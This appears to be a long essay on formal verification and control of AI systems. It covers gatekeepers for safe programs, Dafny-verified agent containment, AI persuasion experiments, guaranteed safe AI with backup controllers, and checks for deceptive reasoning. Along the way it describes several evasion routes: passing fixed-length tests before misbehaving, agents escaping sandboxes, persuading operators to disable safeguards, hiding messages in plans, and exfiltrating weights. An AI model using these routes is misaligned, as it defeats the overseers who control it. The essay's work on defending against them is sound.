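Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so after that many steps it must have repeated a state and will do nothing new. With 100 bits of memory, a machine running at a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through every state.

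Sandboxing a one-hour program for an hour may be acceptable. Sandboxing an AI system that acts on the world is harder, because the sandbox would have to reproduce the world's responses, which requires a world model.

The programs in these proofs are built to defeat a particular checker. To find out how often checkers fail on ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and left out those whose safety remained unresolved. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program at every length.

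Longer tests did not fix the errors about secrets. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Every compliant program it rejected at 1,024 and 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output was always longer when the test stopped.

These rates apply to randomly chosen instructions, but developers do not choose AI systems at random. A system that gains by passing a fixed-length test could wait until the test is over to misbehave. *The Alignment Trap* argues for studying the worst case on these grounds, because a capable system with the wrong goal can be expected to look for cases its checker handles badly. If the checker is sound, however, a program that is hard to check can only be rejected or use up the checker's time.

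### What a gatekeeper has to admit

A gatekeeper does not need to classify every program. Let *P* be the set of safe programs, *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the programs that it does admit. It meets all its obligations and admits nothing unsafe when

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

which means that everything in *O* is in *A* and everything in *A* is in *P*. Pérez-Acle calls such an *A* a *separator*, because it separates what the gatekeeper must let in from what it must keep out. Safe programs that nobody is obliged to admit may fall on either side.

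By the admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some separator is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a program belongs to it. If the gatekeeper may fail to reach a verdict on some programs, the separator only has to be confirmable. That requires a procedure that eventually confirms every program in the separator and never confirms one outside it.

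Suppose a library lets an AI write programs that work on its catalogue. These programs must never use the instruction that erases the catalogue, and the library has promised to run any program that only searches, counts and prints. The library's gatekeeper admits a program if its code does not contain the erase instruction.

| Program | Must the library run it? | Is it safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
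| Count the books by each author | Yes | Yes | Admit |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and save it to a file | No | Yes | Admit |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then erase the catalogue | No | Only if the conjecture is true | Refuse |
| Erase the catalogue | No | No | Refuse |

The gatekeeper gives the right answer about every program the library has promised to run, without having to settle Goldbach's conjecture. It may be refusing a safe program in the third row, but nobody at the library needs that program.

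Whether a separator exists depends on what the library promises to run. If it promises nothing, the gatekeeper can refuse every program, which is safe but useless, like the network that outputs only zeros. If the library promises to run a finite list of safe programs, that list is a separator. Pérez-Acle gives an infinite example that works for all three rules, the set of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs from their text.

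If the library promises to run every safe program, *O* and *P* are the same set and no separator exists. A weaker promise can also be impossible to keep. Suppose the library must run every safe program marked "urgent" and may refuse the rest. Anyone can mark any program urgent, so the gatekeeper would still have to recognise every safe program. Randomness would not help, because a randomised gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program can do no more than a deterministic one that may leave programs waiting.

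In Hubinger's terms, *A* ⊆ *P* is the basic acceptability condition, and competitiveness concerns *O*. Competitiveness is a weaker requirement than the theorem's, because developers need the property to admit only one system that is good enough, rather than a particular list of systems. For any single safe system, a separator trivially exists, namely the list containing only that system.

However, a separator can exist without anyone knowing that it is one. Consider a list containing only a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and erases the catalogue if it finds one. Whether that list is safe depends on whether the conjecture is true, which nobody knows. Someone still has to prove that every program in *A* is safe. That is easy for programs with no erase instruction, because reading their text is enough to show it.

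Authors can often avoid a refusal by rewriting their programs. If a safe program contains the erase instruction, its author can replace every occurrence with "stop". The original program never reaches that instruction, so the new version does the same thing and passes the check. The library's rule therefore refuses many safe programs without excluding any safe behaviour. The theorem covers only gatekeepers that admit or refuse the original program, but an author, including an AI, can write the acceptable version from the start.

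This works because the forbidden act is a single recognisable instruction. A program could also destroy the catalogue by overwriting each record with blanks, which the check would allow. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in the model is a specified event and does not represent harm in general. Defining the forbidden act broadly enough is the problem described in premise 3, and that problem would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

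Crude checks can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a certain type with three, four or five internal states, small enough for exact classification. Banning the forbidden operation outright admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state models but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. For secrets, banning all publication admitted 35.3% of the safe three-state models and 10.9% of the safe five-state ones. Undecidability did not cause these rejections, because an exact check was available. More careful methods did better in another experiment, reaching a verdict on safety for 98.2% of the 483,641 shortest programs, with no errors.

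Engineers already use checks of this kind. Linux has a verifier that admits only extension programs it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, each program arrives with a proof, so the checker only has to confirm the proof, not find one. Neither system can admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle suggests that researchers next choose one real application and ask whether a separator exists for it.

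### Systems that always stop

The proofs about the three rules rely on programs that might run forever, so one response is to build only systems that stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) defend this response in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*. The other papers discussed here are unreviewed preprints, although several of their central proofs are short adaptations of classical ones.

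An ordinary feed-forward neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If the input is *L* bits long, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs and use a "judge" program to test each output. Whether every output is acceptable is therefore decidable, but even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, too many to test. Melo and colleagues consider it more practical to run the judge on each output as the network produces it and replace any unacceptable output with a standard acceptable one. Every output then satisfies the judge, however the network works. They assume the judge already exists, and they call writing it the main difficulty in practice.

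Even if each run of a model is guaranteed to stop, an AI agent that runs the model in a loop may continue forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also point out that a system that always stops may still be misaligned, because stopping only makes it possible in principle to find out whether it is aligned.

Even if a system always stops, questions about its behavior can be undecidable when it can receive infinitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that receives a number *n*, runs a program *Q* for *n* steps, and outputs 1 if *Q* has stopped and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 would require deciding whether *Q* stops. The network avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length.

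*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects to this approach. It accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system but proves that no algorithm can certify it across every possible finite configuration. It argues that an AI that can rewrite itself needs the broader guarantee, because such an AI could turn into any of those configurations. It also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can always determine in advance whether the next change will preserve safety.

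Developers could avoid this by requiring each new version to pass the gatekeeper before it runs, as any other program must. A sound gatekeeper would refuse any change it could not certify, including some good ones. The paper discusses such pauses for recertification and replies that a series of certificates never guarantees that safety will persist. That is true of a guarantee given in advance. But if no uncertified version can run, every version that does run is safe, and the system may stop improving when it cannot find an acceptable change.

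Another of its theorems covers every verifier that observes a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs and accepts the system if that behaviour looks correct. Such a verifier can certify a system that misbehaves on every other input. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but a verifier can also examine the system itself, as in the calculation of the car's maximum speed.

### Problems that are decidable but hard

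*The Alignment Trap* proves that verifying a policy is hard even when everything is finite. Take a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables, and build a policy that takes values for the variables as input and does something harmful if they make the formula false. The policy is safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. This makes the problem *coNP-complete*. One bad input proves a policy unsafe, but nobody knows a method that can quickly prove in every case that no bad input exists, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

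The result also holds when people tolerate some errors, as long as the tolerated rate is below the smallest non-zero rate the policy could have, which in this example is one input in 2¹⁰⁰. The paper applies the result to a required error rate of one in a billion, but the theorem does not cover that rate here because it is far above one in 2¹⁰⁰. A few billion random tests would probably reveal an error rate of one in a billion, although they would not provide a worst-case guarantee.

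Großmann lists similar results for other systems. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. For a simplified model of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, verification can require an exponential amount of memory in the worst case. Großmann adds that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. *The Alignment Trap* also accepts that verification can stay feasible if developers limit what a system can express. Its proof assumes a system that can represent any formula, so developers who want a guarantee can choose a less expressive system.

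### Safety and matching people

A sound gatekeeper sometimes has to refuse or abstain, which might prevent a system that relies on one from being competitive. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a version of this in which a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI, as they define those terms. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

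The proof gives the system a program to assess. The program runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the system answers "always stops", and otherwise stops immediately. A safe system cannot answer "always stops", because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. People who assume that the system is safe can therefore prove that the program stops. They have solved a problem that the system cannot, so by these definitions no safe and trusted system is an AGI. Training a new system to handle that program does not help, because someone can write another program of the same kind that runs the new system.

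Panigrahy and Sharan point out that their definitions are strict and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A company choosing software would be unlikely to reject a product because it cannot answer a self-referential question. The theorem therefore does not show that safe systems would be uncompetitive in the sense relevant to an acceptability property.

### What remains of premise 1

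Undecidability results do not prove premise 1, because a sufficient property need not classify every program correctly. They rule out an exact test for all programs. They still allow a test that only safe programs pass, and developers can build programs to pass it, although it will reject some safe programs.

For ordinary software, a checker that rejects some safe programs often does little harm, because a programmer whose safe code fails Rust's borrow checker can usually rewrite it. Developers do not write a neural network's weights by hand, so they would have to train the network to have the property or run it inside a simpler program that they can check. How much less useful either method would make the network depends on the systems developers can build, which cannot be determined from a theorem about all programs.

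## Guarantees about an AI system's actions and their predicted effects

The program around a neural network can be far simpler than the network. When a company uses a language model as an agent, the model only produces text. Ordinary software called an *agentic framework* reads that text, works out which action it specifies, and carries it out, for example by opening a file, making a payment or starting another program. This software can be short enough to verify. If someone proves that it never carries out a forbidden action, the proof holds even if nobody understands the model. The property proved is a boundary property, which means that it restricts the typed actions and effects that pass from an AI system to the outside, not the meaning of what the system says.

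### Proofs that hold for any model

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a boundary property for a small agentic framework. They compare their approach to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever caused the failure. Similarly, they want the software around an AI agent to work regardless of the model's capabilities or goals.

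An action's *type* lists every form the action can take. A framework might accept only "read a file", "call a tool" and "stop", with whatever file or tool name the model supplies. Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker. Dafny lets a programmer declare a procedure and its type without writing the procedure itself. The checker must then allow for every value of that type, which verification researchers call *havoc*. Moon and Varshney treat the AI model as the unwritten procedure, so their proof covers every sequence of actions that any model could request.

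The proof compares two descriptions of the framework. A short abstract model *M* describes what should happen, and a more detailed model *I* describes how the implementation works. Each starts in some state. When it receives an action *a* in state *s*, it produces an event *e* at the boundary, such as a payment or a refusal, and moves to a new state *s*′. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true or false of each such step. Whoever writes the proof also defines which states of *M* correspond to which states of *I*, and does the same for events. The implementation *refines* the abstract model if three conditions hold:

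- **R1:** The two starting states correspond.
- **R2:** Whenever two states correspond and the implementation takes a step, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a corresponding event and end in a corresponding state.
- **R3:** If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching step of the implementation satisfies the real policy.

The soundness theorem assumes R1, R2 and R3, and also that the abstract model obeys its policy at every step for every possible sequence of actions. Under these assumptions, the implementation obeys the real policy at every step, however the AI chooses its actions. The proof goes step by step. R1 gives a pair of corresponding starting states. For each real step, R2 gives a matching abstract step with the same actions. The abstract steps obey the abstract policy by assumption, so by R3 the real steps obey the real policy.

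For example, an assistant might be allowed to pay a company's bills up to a total of £500 a day. The abstract model stores one number, the day's total so far, and rejects any payment that would take the total above £500. The code stores a list of payments, and a list corresponds to a total if its payments add up to that total.

| Request | Total in the abstract model | List in the code | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
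| Pay £200 | 200 | 200 | Payment |
| Pay £250 | 450 | 200, 250 | Payment |
| Pay £100 | 450 | 200, 250 | Refusal |

Suppose a programmer had mistakenly checked each payment, rather than the total, against the limit. The code would pay the last £100. The abstract model has no matching step, so R2 would fail and Dafny would not accept the proof. The proof has to cover every sequence of requests, so nobody needs to think of this particular one.

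If the property *A*(*M*) is that a model running inside this framework never breaks the policy, then an overseer that accepts only such proofs satisfies *O*(*M*) → *A*(*M*) for every model, including deceptive ones. Hubinger's basic oversight condition did not require this mechanical check.

### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework that describes an agent's work as a graph. Each node does part of the job, and its output selects the next node. The verified interface gives the AI four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read only files inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a set number of steps.

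Language models wrote most of the formal material, including the proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used between 1.6 million and 3.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Moon and Varshney then compiled the verified code into Python and tested it with both permitted and forbidden actions. The code recorded only permitted events.

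PocketFlow is deliberately minimal, and its developer advertises it as 100 lines long. Moon and Varshney have not yet tested whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens of action types and more complicated rules for choosing between them.

### What must pass through the interface

The theorem covers only events that appear in the model. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*: every external effect the agent can cause passes through the typed interface and has a corresponding event in the model. An agent violates this assumption if it can reach the network directly or exploits a bug in the operating system. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and could give a program unauthorized privileges. They recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if something bypasses the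 framework.

This assumption is hard to meet in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents reached outside systems from environments meant to be isolated. Those environments did not have verified frameworks, so the incidents do not count against the theorem. But a proof about the framework would not have helped wherever an agent could get out by bypassing it.

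A proof can also be correct while the policy omits something important. Suppose the type in the payments example allows negative amounts. The assistant could request a payment of −£10,000, which the bank ignores, and then pay out £10,400. The recorded total would be £400, so the code would obey the policy while paying out more than twenty times the intended limit. Dafny would still accept the code, because it only checks code against the policy it is given. Users also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the small piece of code that converts the model's output into a typed action, though not the model itself.

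The guarantee is stronger when the interface is narrower. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a proof that the agent used only permitted actions excludes very little, and coding agents usually need an action almost that broad. Even a narrower action such as "run the tests" executes code that the agent may have written, and that code could do anything the sandbox allows. Developers who want a strong boundary property for a coding agent must therefore make the agent less useful or rely on isolation they have not verified.

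A narrow interface works well against some routes to catastrophe. Moon and Varshney list copying a model's weights to an outside server, making irreversible financial transactions, deleting databases and tampering with monitoring. All of these have to cross the boundary as actions, so an agent, however intelligent, cannot do them through the framework if the interface has no action that does them. Checking the property also requires much less knowledge of the world than predicting consequences, since a program can check whether a server is on a list without knowing what would happen if it received the weights.

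Moon and Varshney state that their method does not cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation. If an agent can send email, a policy can restrict who receives its messages and how long they are, but it can't stop the agent from lying in them. An agent that can't transfer money itself might still persuade an accountant to transfer it.

### Persuasion through permitted text

How serious this gap is depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The experts chose and researched their issues in advance, practised for hours, and competed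 for £1,000 bonuses.

AI changed people's attitudes by about 13.9 percentage points more than a control conversation did. It beat the debaters by 6 points. In a follow-up experiment, debaters trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. They still lost by about 4 points. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write at human speed and length:

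| Persuader | Words per message | Delay between messages | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | |

The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

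In another experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a fundraiser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the conversations about attitudes, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

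The participants in these experiments were online volunteers who had agreed to have the conversations, and none of them was guarding a dangerous system. Changing an opinion or giving away part of a pound is also far less serious than helping to cause a catastrophe. A trained operator who expected manipulation might be harder to persuade. But an operator who works with an AI system every day gives it far more time than the typical 14 minutes in the studies of attitudes, and an effect that fades within months could still be enough if the operator only has to approve something once.

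A boundary property could enforce Hackenburg and colleagues' restriction, because a program can count words and make the AI wait. In their experiment, the restriction removed about 4 points of the AI's roughly 14-point persuasive effect, leaving it about as persuasive as a coached world-championship debater. To reduce the effect further, developers would have to restrict content as well, for instance by letting the system only fill in a standard form. That might suit a system that reports on machinery's condition, but it would make a chatbot useless.

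### World model, specification and verifier

A boundary property concerns what a system does, so it cannot exclude harm from an action that the property's author permitted without foreseeing that harm. *Guaranteed safe AI* tries to address this by checking predicted effects. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a checker without a world model can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people often care about how outcomes relate to inputs. The approach uses a world model to predict what each output could lead to, a safety specification to define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier to establish that the system satisfies the specification. An output can take effect only if the verifier approves it.

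For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's other components, other road users, the layout of the road and the weather. The specification would be a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others. The car would also have a monitor to detect situations the main model does not cover, and a backup system with a smaller set of rules that must hold even in those situations.

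*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against ones made by people | Ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
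| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
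| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | The same coverage, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

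The numbers rank options only within a column. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but the other components can vary. One system can combine a precise model of its own sensors with a cruder model of people. A full value specification is level 7 in the middle column, and premise 4 as originally worded would require something equally hard to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends starting with much more modest applications, such as AI hardware that stops working after a fixed time or outside a particular area.

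A verifier does not have to prove that failure is impossible. It could instead prove that the chance of a failure is below some limit. For a catastrophe that limit would have to be extremely low, and it would also have to allow for mistakes in the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple rule for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that a system is safe for *n* steps according to the model. The probability that it is really safe for all of those steps is then at least

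(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a minute, the guarantee is 99% for the first 100 minutes but only 36% for a week. Guaranteeing 99% for a week would need a model about a hundred times more reliable.

### Short horizons and recoverable states

One response is to verify a system for a short period and require a new proof before it may continue. If the proof doesn't arrive, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Shorter periods help because the verifier can begin each one with fresh measurements, and because people can stop using the model once it starts making bad predictions. Dividing a week into shorter periods does not by itself improve the 36%, because the week still contains the same number of steps. Short periods are also easier to verify, since fewer things can happen in them, but the verifier has to finish sooner, so the best length depends on the application.

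Switching off a system's controller can be dangerous. A moving car, for example, needs a backup that can bring it to a halt safely. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more conservative controller can take over. The verifier checks that the simpler controller could still return the system to safety after the advanced controller acts, not that everything the advanced controller does is safe in the long run.

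Imagine a dam that overflows and floods a town if the water behind it rises above 10 metres. An advanced AI controller decides every hour how much water to release, and aims to generate as much electricity as possible. In the worst storm the designers allow for, the level rises by 1 metre an hour if the gates are shut. A backup controller can only open all the gates. They take an hour to open, and the level then falls even in the worst storm.

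If the level is 9 metres or less when the backup starts, the water can rise by at most 1 metre before the gates are open, so it does not overflow. Every level up to 9 metres is therefore *recoverable*. Each hour the verifier works out how high the water could be at the end of the next hour:

| Level now | What the advanced controller proposes | Highest possible level after an hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
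| 7.5 m | Keep the gates shut | 8.5 m | Allow it |
| 8.4 m | Keep the gates shut | 9.4 m | Start the backup now |
| 8.4 m | Release half of the greatest possible inflow | 8.9 m | Allow it |

The system starts in a recoverable state, and every action that the verifier allows leaves it in one. When the verifier rejects an action, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. The dam therefore never overflows, although each check covers at most the next hour. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version that checks at least two steps ahead, which leaves time to switch controllers.

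This also simplifies the specification. Like the warehouse robot, the dam poses a reach-avoid problem. Its owner might want 8 metres of water by Friday and never more than 10. The verifier needs to enforce only the 10-metre limit and can leave the 8-metre target to the advanced controller. Nobody has to specify how to run the dam well, and the verification does not depend on the controller's reasons. The drawback is that the advanced controller may not deliberately use the top metre of the reservoir. If that metre is worth little, the property is competitive as well.

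The guarantee still depends on the estimate of the worst storm, on accurate sensors, and on gates that open when they should. It also depends on something like effect exclusivity, because if the advanced controller can message the engineers as well as set the gates, it could persuade them to disconnect the backup, and a check on the water level would not detect this in time.

A backup controller cannot reverse every harm. If a system sends its weights to a stranger, no simple program can retrieve every copy, and no program can reliably restore the opinions an operator held before a conversation. The verifier would have to block the first step toward such harms.

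A plan can also carry a hidden message to the people who read it, even when every action in it is safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring the AI to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A less strict version limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can convey. For example, a choice among 1,024 equally acceptable railway timetables can convey up to 10 bits. This approach works for tasks with precise requirements, but few prose-writing tasks have a unique correct answer.

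### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson, the critic of provably safe DNA synthesis, objects that existing proofs cover much less than this approach needs. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, this guaranteed that the program would run as designed and would not fail because of bugs in its code, but it did not guarantee the physical landing, the success of the mission or the reliability of the computer's hardware. A defective transistor could have crashed the program despite the proof. Dickson also cites an analysis in which software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

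*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, and that engineers have so far formally verified only systems simpler than those Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to cover. It replies that an inexact model can still support a guarantee about the physical world if it is a sound over-approximation. It also points to monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller when the two differ. The paper argues that any other way of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least states them openly for people to examine.

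The reply is convincing for the dam, where engineers can estimate the greatest inflow and the backup has an hour to act. It is less convincing for the lander, because a guarantee about landing would need limits on the wind, the density of the atmosphere and the roughness of the ground, and a spacecraft that is already falling may have no safe state to return to. Dickson's example shows that much work remains after the software is verified before the outcome can be, but it does not show that this work is impossible for every physical system.

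Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who doubted that sound over-approximations would be feasible, thought monitoring was an excellent idea but wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That claim is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. But it is a fair complaint about the name "guaranteed safe AI". Another commenter, who works on the approach, called the name a misnomer because the approach provides only some of several layers of protection.

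Its defenders also restrict it to AI systems that could greatly help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new physical principles by reasoning or simulation alone. A more capable system might find an effect that no human-made world model includes. Besides chatbots, the defenders exclude problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the differences between people average out over a large population.

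*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explains why it is difficult to guarantee that a chatbot's advice is harmless. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world and the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. They would then not have to predict the consequences of the advice, but they would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

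Text that people read is a problem for both kinds of guarantee. A boundary property can permit the text regardless of its meaning, and a check on predicted effects would need a model of the reader, which nobody has.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

Proofs used to be one of the main obstacles to verifying software, because experts had to write them by hand. Developers can safely give this work to an AI system they don't trust, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The checker rejects bad proofs, so developers can rely on a proof it accepts, whatever the AI was trying to achieve.

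Automated proof writing has improved quickly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By 2026, Moon and Varshney could use general-purpose language models to write the proofs for PocketFlow. Making proofs easier to produce makes verified systems more competitive, because developers can redo the proofs whenever they change the software. They can also reuse a specification and world model for later AI systems, so the work of writing these isn't repeated for each one.

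A proof checker can verify a proof, but nothing mechanical can establish that a specification captures what people meant. To guard against bad specifications, the normal version of Moon and Varshney's process hid the framework's code from the language model that wrote the safety property, so the model could not just describe whatever the code already did. Each specification also had to be valid Dafny, and Dafny had to reject both a version with the substance of the proof removed and a version with a deliberate mistake.

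A useless specification passed all three. It came from a comparison run in which the language model had access to the code. The agent kept a list of the documents it read and was supposed to read only approved ones. The template for the safety property had no place for documents, but it required every tool call to be on an approved list. A language model without access to the code treated reading a document as a tool call, so the rule applied to the documents. The model with access left the record of tool calls empty because the agent made none. An empty record contains no unapproved calls, so the rule was true and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing restricted which documents the agent read.

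Moon and Varshney found this problem by comparing the two versions, and they propose a further test to reject rules about records that are always empty. That test would catch this mistake but not the negative payments, where the record fills up normally. AI can help people look for such gaps. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to generate surprising cases that a draft specification would permit, while people keep control of the final text. It warns against automating the modelling completely, because people would then inherit the AI's mistakes, including deliberate ones. Better proof-finding therefore makes a property easier to verify but no more likely to be sufficient.

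ARIA, a British public research agency, began its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million and has since changed its plans because AI improved so quickly. Technical Area 1 was to build a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 included a plan to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities that the rest of the programme needed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. Based on the trend over the last four or five frontier models, the programme's director had come to expect many of those capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help.

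ARIA later announced that it was expanding Technical Area 1 and moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann, who wrote the reply to the approach's critics, now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, she describes the original aim from early 2024 as demonstrating that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business-critical and safety-critical domains. ARIA is now funding eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in commercial use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still accepts funding applications, but it expects to fund only a few and may fund none in a given round.

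Software and hardware are sensible places to start because engineers designed them and can describe much of their behaviour precisely. Hatfield-Dodds had asked to see a demonstration project, and a verified container for a widely used AI agent would be a good one. But it would demonstrate a boundary property, and his strongest doubts were about modelling the world outside the container.

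## Properties of how a model reasons

Checking an AI system's outputs is difficult when they are persuasive text, because the checker would have to predict how people will react. Some researchers hope to avoid this by checking how the model produced the text. A model that never looks for ways to manipulate people might still mislead someone by accident, but it would be unlikely to mislead people persistently and skilfully enough to gain power over them.

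### Ruling out the effort

This approach relies on many catastrophes being difficult to cause. To take control of a country, an AI system would have to plan over weeks or months, hide what it was doing and recover from setbacks. Random errors would not produce such a campaign. If a checker could establish that a model never makes this kind of sustained, intelligent effort, that would rule out every catastrophe that requires it. The checker would not need a list of catastrophes, and the model would not be searching for the nearest strategy that had not been blocked.

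Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, defended this hope in a comment on Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). He argued that what gives a system an incentive to cause a catastrophe is different from what makes human values hard to specify, so researchers might be able to remove the incentive without solving the specification problem. Abram Demski, another researcher, was wary of doing this by adding penalties to a system's goal. He compared it to locking an AI in a box, since both require designers to anticipate how something smarter than they are will approach an obstacle. But he agreed that a really good understanding of the incentives could provide a solution.

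The argument does not cover catastrophes that take little effort, or those where people supply the effort. If a single command can open all the gates of a dam, a confused model can flood the town as easily as a scheming one. People can also supply the effort themselves, for instance by asking an obedient model to help with each step of an attack. At best, a property of how a model reasons excludes malign failures, and developers would need something else, such as a boundary property, to exclude the others.

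Christiano claims that a malign failure has to use parts of the model that were active in training. He concludes that developers may not need to analyse the model in the abstract, because they can watch what it does on actual training data. As an illustration, he imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always solve them, so the aliens find nothing wrong when they test their behaviour. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape.

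A commenter thought this assumed that models do not generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano denied this, replying that a model may behave intelligently in new situations but must do so with parts that training has already exercised. Even if he is right, those parts may have innocent uses. A model that negotiates prices has to predict what people will believe, and could use the same ability to deceive its developers. Watching it negotiate would reveal the ability but not necessarily when the model would misuse it.

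### Checking for a precursor

Hubinger advises checking for a condition that a model must lose before it can become deceptive, rather than looking for deception itself. If the condition is myopia, for example, the checker flags the model when it starts to care about the future, before it has any reason to hide this.

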